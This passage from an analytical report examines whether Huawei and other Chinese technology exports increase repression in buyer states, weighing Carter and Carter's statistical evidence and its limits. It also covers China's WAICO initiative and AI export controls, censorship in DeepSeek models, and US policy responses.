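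V-Dem's scale has no natural units, so the effect is easier to judge against the gap between autocracies and democracies. The average filtering score is 0.94 for autocracies and −1.28 for democracies, a gap of 2.22, with higher scores meaning worse filtering. A Huawei transfer raised an autocracy's score by 0.399, or 18 percent of that gap. That is a noticeable change, but most of the difference in filtering between the two kinds of country has nothing to do with Huawei.

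Carter and Carter found "no clear or consistent" effect in democracies, which is a weaker claim than finding no effect. Their filtering estimates for democracies are small but positive at every size of transfer, and the estimate of 0.140 for transfers of at least $250,000 is unlikely to be due to chance. For social media monitoring, the plausible range in democracies is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in autocracies.

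The results also depend on the threshold for calling a country a democracy. Carter and Carter (2024) report checks in their *Online Appendix* in which a lower threshold adds more borderline cases to the democratic group. The estimated increase in monitoring in that group is then 0.394, almost exactly the main estimate for autocracies. Another set of checks suggests that courts, journalists and civil society are the likely safeguards. V-Dem rates the rule of law from 0 to 1. The model implies that a transfer raises filtering by about 0.45 in a democracy that scores 0.4, and by almost nothing in one that scores 0.8. This is some of the best statistical support for the view that the buyer's institutions determine how it uses the technology.

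### How far to trust the estimates

The finding on monitoring is the least secure of the four. When Carter and Carter used a different statistical method, the effect in autocracies fell from 0.395 to 0.041, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effects on filtering, shutdowns and arrests shrank but remained distinguishable from zero. Monitoring is also the hardest of the four for outside experts to observe, because they can check whether a website is blocked but cannot see a police analyst reading posts.

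Expert ratings may also be biased, because an expert who knows that a government has bought Chinese equipment may assume that repression has increased. To test for this, Carter and Carter examined whether other kinds of Chinese involvement, such as aid and arms, went with higher repression scores. They report no evidence that it did, but in their results for autocracies, large amounts of Chinese official finance went with increases in both monitoring and arrests. The experts may have been reacting to China's presence, or some of the finance may have paid for telecoms projects. The evidence of a link with filtering was weaker, although the estimate was still positive.

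They also repeated the analysis using Freedom House's internet freedom scores. Autocracies that received transfers of at least $1 million lost about three points on a 100-point scale. This change is in the same direction as the main result, but these scores are also expert judgements and cover far fewer countries and years.

Huawei's contracts often contain confidentiality clauses, so some recipients must be missing from the list of projects and counted in the comparison group instead. Carter and Carter argue that this makes their estimates too low, because they are partly comparing recipients with other recipients. That is right if contracts go missing more or less at random. If contracts are more likely to surface in countries where reporters are already investigating repression, the estimates could be too high. Many contracts may be missing. Chilukuri and Scanlon put Chinese bank lending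 to Huawei projects at $14.8 billion, about nine times the value of all the transfers in Carter and Carter's study, though the two totals cover different years and may define projects differently.

About 90 percent of the projects' value was in communications, a category that covers ordinary phone and internet networks as well as surveillance equipment. Most of the projects were not surveillance systems in the narrow sense. The largest item was a $300 million credit to Indonesia's state telecoms company. The results therefore concern Huawei's digital infrastructure in general and provide little evidence about the effect of a safe city system on its own. The data also end in 2017, the year before the founding of Geedge, whose equipment was designed for censorship.

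This difference in products may explain why the two statistical studies disagree about who buys. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese facial recognition deals are disproportionately with autocracies. Carter and Carter found no such pattern in Huawei's transfers once they controlled for population, income and Chinese aid. Almost every poor country wants a cheaper phone network, whatever its politics, while facial recognition appeals more to governments worried about protests.

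The unrest finding makes it more likely that some governments were already planning a crackdown when they bought the technology. Carter and Carter control for protests and coups, and their method predicted recipients' scores well in the years just before a transfer. Neither the controls nor the accurate predictions can rule out that a government decided to crack down at the same time as it decided to buy.

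Carter and Carter's estimates also cannot show that Huawei's equipment increases repression more than a competitor's would. They found that wider internet access and more phone lines did not increase repression, and concluded that Huawei's transfers are distinctive. But those measures record how many people are connected, not who built the network. They did not run a fair test, which would apply the same method to sales by Ericsson, Nokia or Cisco to autocracies.

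## What China and the United States say and do

Chinese officials explain China's technology exports in terms of development and hardly mention surveillance. They say that every country has a right to develop AI, that Western companies have left poorer countries on the wrong side of a digital divide, and that China will help close it without interfering in other countries' politics. They describe AI as an international public good.

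Xi turned this into a formal proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing in October 2023. Under its principles, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. The principles also state that suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and that no state should use AI to interfere in another's internal affairs or form blocs to hold others back.

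Even American evidence partly supports the complaint about the divide. Chilukuri and Scanlon concede that no Western competitor could match Huawei's and ZTE's subsidised offers when the world moved to 4G and 5G. The G7 group of rich democracies later promised $600 billion for infrastructure abroad, but by October 2025 the United States had mobilised only about a tenth of that.

Non-interference is a more awkward principle because a supplier that defers to the buyer's laws has little reason to ask how the police will use the cameras, even in Myanmar, where the junta writes the laws.

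### The new organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO is outside the United Nations system, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, still attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

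The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Ethiopia, whose governments the Geedge files identify as clients. Brazil, South Africa and Kenya also signed, so not all the founders are autocracies. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, joined at the end of July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

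Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement article by article. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI, although a police camera network would presumably count as civilian. Its functions include training, joint research, work on open-source AI, and aligning members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these functions lets it inspect an AI system or punish a member.

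WAICO's most practical function may be a platform that matches supply and demand among members. China is by far the largest AI producer in the group, so the platform would probably lead most buyers to Chinese products. Companies and individuals can also donate to WAICO if its Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes, so Huawei or Alibaba could become donors.

The Council decides by consensus where it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and Magliveras worries that a three-member WAICO could take decisions on a single vote. Under a two-thirds rule, that could happen only if the other member present abstained. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China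 Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first to ratify among the founding members, who by then numbered 38.

### What Xi promised

The day after the signing, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over the next five years, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). If 130 countries shared the places equally, each would get seven or eight a year. He also promised AI centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and said 30 countries would get access to a Chinese weather warning system that uses AI.

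Whether China will deliver all this is still unknown. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments published by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová says that WAICO so far seems mostly to group together projects China already runs with individual countries. She adds that its vagueness fits China's recent habit of announcing initiatives.

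China has already delivered AI models. Xi urged countries to encourage open-source AI, and the Chinese government released a plan to promote its models abroad. Most of these models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Xinhua puts their total downloads at more than 10 billion, but this is a poor guide to the number of users, because one company's servers may download the same model thousands of times and someone who tries a model once may never use it again.

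Xi also called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", a clear reference to American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

### What China wants to keep

Three months later, Beijing used national security to justify export controls of its own. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft list that would ban or restrict the export of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the banned items would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, AI agents that serve national defence, and the design of some advanced AI chips. Companies could still export the restricted items if they followed the rules.

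The controls have wide exemptions. They would apply when a company deploys abroad a model containing restricted technology, but not when foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public would also be exempt, and the commerce ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that exporters had to register certain transfers immediately, while public consultation ran until 15 November.

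The draft followed a Reuters report in July, ten days before Xi's speech, that regulators had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open-weight ones. In *China wants the world to use its AI*, a column for Singapore's Straits Times, Tan (2026) sees Beijing as having two competing aims, making Chinese technology indispensable abroad and keeping the most valuable parts of it under control.

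The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. One danger it cited as a reason, AI that can write malicious software on its own, is real. None of the reported reasons concerns what foreign police do with Chinese products. China's government is evidently willing to restrict AI exports when it sees a threat to China, but nothing in the draft suggests it would do so to protect people in the buying country.

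### Cameras and language models

Camera networks and chatbots give their users different powers and give Beijing different opportunities, but people on both sides of the dispute often group them as "Chinese AI".

| Export | What the user gets | What Beijing could get |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance system | Tools for watching people or blocking traffic, often with engineers to run them | Leverage through maintenance; data, if the engineers or a remote connection can reach it |
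| AI service on Chinese computers | Answers from a model that the provider runs | Users' questions and files, if the provider hands them over; the ability to cut off access |
| Downloaded open-weight model | A copy to run and alter | Some influence over the answers people read, but no automatic supply of data and no way to take the copy back |

The October draft therefore exempts the online services, which could give Beijing the most data and control, but would restrict some new deployments on foreign computers.

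The categories also overlap. A police force could use a downloaded language model to translate or summarise thousands of intercepted messages, work that once needed many analysts. Thibaut describes Chinese "AI-in-a-box" products, which combine a model with the hardware to run it, for places with little computing power. Their buyers depend on the vendor far more than someone who downloads only the model.

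Measurements of AI adoption in poorer countries are rough. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that use of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese chatbot, was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Microsoft sells a rival product and cannot see DeepSeek's records, but it has little reason to exaggerate a competitor's success, except perhaps to make US officials worry about Chinese competition.

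Tests have found political censorship in Chinese AI models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The centre is hardly neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on China. Still, anyone can see the censorship by asking DeepSeek's chatbot about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

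Users who have the weights can change this censorship by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions the original refused. A ministry or a school that installs the original gets the censorship with it, and most buyers probably will not retrain the model. This influence over information matters, but it is very different from helping the police find a protester.

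### Washington's restrictions and its sales offer

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, citing national security. That October it added Hikvision, Dahua and several Chinese AI companies for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, a region in western China. Only the second decision concerned surveillance, and only surveillance inside China. Neither decision stopped foreign governments from buying the companies' products. Huawei earned nearly $50 billion abroad in 2024, and Chilukuri and Scanlon report that Hikvision has exported cameras to more than 155 countries.

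Restrictions also don't provide the cameras a city wants or the data centre a ministry wants. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI abroad, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. Groups of companies would propose the packages, and the government would help with finance and diplomacy. The programme was still taking shape in October 2025, when Chilukuri and Scanlon advised the administration to concentrate on a few important markets and to include smart-city products with protections for civil rights, because American companies had no complete smart-city package to compete with Huawei's.

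The administration has since made the United States look like a less dependable supplier. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic, on national security grounds. It later eased the restrictions on one, Fable, but in mid-July only selected American organisations could use the other, Mythos, which is especially good at finding software vulnerabilities. There were serious reasons for caution about Mythos, but a foreign ministry planning to build its services on American AI will have noticed how quickly access can end. Blablová thinks China may now seem the more predictable partner.

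### From cheap supply to political influence

Chilukuri and Scanlon make the most detailed strategic case against the Digital Silk Road. They argue that cheap supply wins contracts, contracts make the buyer dependent, and dependence gives Beijing data, influence over standards, or political support.

The first step is sound for telecoms and cameras, where state support helps Chinese companies underbid their rivals, but it is much weaker elsewhere. Low prices win customers most easily where the alternatives are poor or missing, but American companies hold 70 percent of the world's cloud market, and American or allied companies built more than 90 percent of the world's undersea cable infrastructure.

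Low prices also have a commercial explanation. Huawei put over 20 percent of its revenue into research in 2024, and foreign sales help pay for that research when richer countries shut the company out. Tan points out that wider use of Chinese models could create demand for Chinese chips and cloud services. Sales made purely for profit can still have political results, because they can leave a buyer reliant on the company that supplied its phone network.

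A buyer's reliance on Chinese technology depends on the product and on what else the buyer has. Police forces that bought a whole safe city system from one vendor are the most dependent on their supplier. But many governments in Feldstein's index bought from a mix of suppliers, as Pakistan did for its firewall. Downloaded models create the least dependence, since a user can switch to another model without replacing physical infrastructure. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis writing in the CEIAS collection, argues that this limits what China can earn, because nobody can charge much for weights that anyone can use.

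Chilukuri and Scanlon cite the Chinese company CloudWalk, which agreed to build a facial recognition system for Zimbabwe in return for access to the country's database of faces. CloudWalk used the images to make its software better at recognizing people who look different from most of its Chinese subjects. The government and the company agreed to this transfer of data, but the people in the photographs had no say in it. Like the Ethiopian traffic data in the Geedge leak, the case shows that data can reach China but not that Beijing's intelligence services have it.

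They also cite a Huawei-built data centre in Papua New Guinea with serious security weaknesses, "seemingly by design". Such weaknesses would make spying easier, but cheap or careless work could also produce them, so they don't by themselves prove intent.

China's influence over standards is so far mostly a prediction. Blablová suggests that Chinese norms may spread more through equipment and models that countries have already installed than through documents. This seems plausible, because engineers tend to build on what they have. WAICO's role in aligning technical standards could also help spread these norms once members have ratified the agreement.

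Thibaut finds that Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam, Cuba and other countries support China's positions on AI governance at the United Nations, and that China deliberately adopts developing countries' own priorities. A government that already agrees with China does not need a data centre to persuade it. Cuba, for example, would probably not vote with the United States even if it had bought its routers from Cisco. To show that contracts change votes, researchers would have to compare a country's voting before and after a contract with that of similar countries that signed none.

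### What the buyers and their critics think

Recipient governments often see the American warnings as self-interested. "We don't care about being listened to by the Chinese," some officials told Chilukuri and Scanlon, who interviewed people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American spying had damaged Washington's credibility, and many officials suspected that it wanted to protect its own access to the world's data. Their view has some merit, but officials who accept foreign spying also give up the privacy of citizens, who may care a good deal about it.

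Rights groups in the buying countries tend to criticize their own governments as well as China. Serbia is one of WAICO's founders, and a digital rights group there, the SHARE Foundation, has campaigned since 2019 against Huawei's cameras in Belgrade. After public opposition, the interior ministry withdrew draft laws that would have allowed biometric surveillance in 2021 and again in 2022. The cameras stayed, but the campaign kept the police from gaining a legal basis for using facial recognition with them. Justice For Myanmar cannot influence legislation in this way, so it concentrates on exposing the companies involved.

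Western sales, such as the German software in Pakistan's phone interception system, complicate the case for treating China as a special danger and weaken the claim that keeping Chinese vendors out would protect Pakistanis. They do not excuse Geedge. A policy that judged sales by the buyer's record would apply to both German and Chinese vendors.

### What official texts can prove about intent

Xi's speeches show how China's government wants other countries to see it, but they are weak evidence of what it privately intends. His 2017 assurance that China would not export its political system does not settle what those intentions are, and neither does the fact that a critic can read the phrase "true multilateralism" as sinister.

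In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an international free-expression organisation, reads China's texts as a programme. Chinese diplomats promote "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls the internet and its technology within its borders. Caster argues that in practice this means deferring to governments that control information, and making authoritarian systems look like legitimate alternatives to ones based on rights. He is right about the principle's effect. As evidence of motive, however, it supports only the conclusion that Beijing doesn't mind whether its customers are repressive, because making other countries more like China would take more than leaving them alone.

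Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a government's aims than speeches. Chinese developers have ordinary commercial reasons to give away models that earn little money, although doing so could look like a policy with only a political rationale: they compete fiercely with one another, and a free model attracts users and undercuts expensive rivals. American companies have also released open-weight models. García Herrero does think that Xi's team wants open-weight systems to become the global default.

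The 5,000 training places Xi announced may turn out to be more revealing, though researchers would learn more from the syllabus than from the number of places. Courses on crop disease and hospital scheduling would support China's account of itself, while courses teaching police to monitor social media would support its critics.
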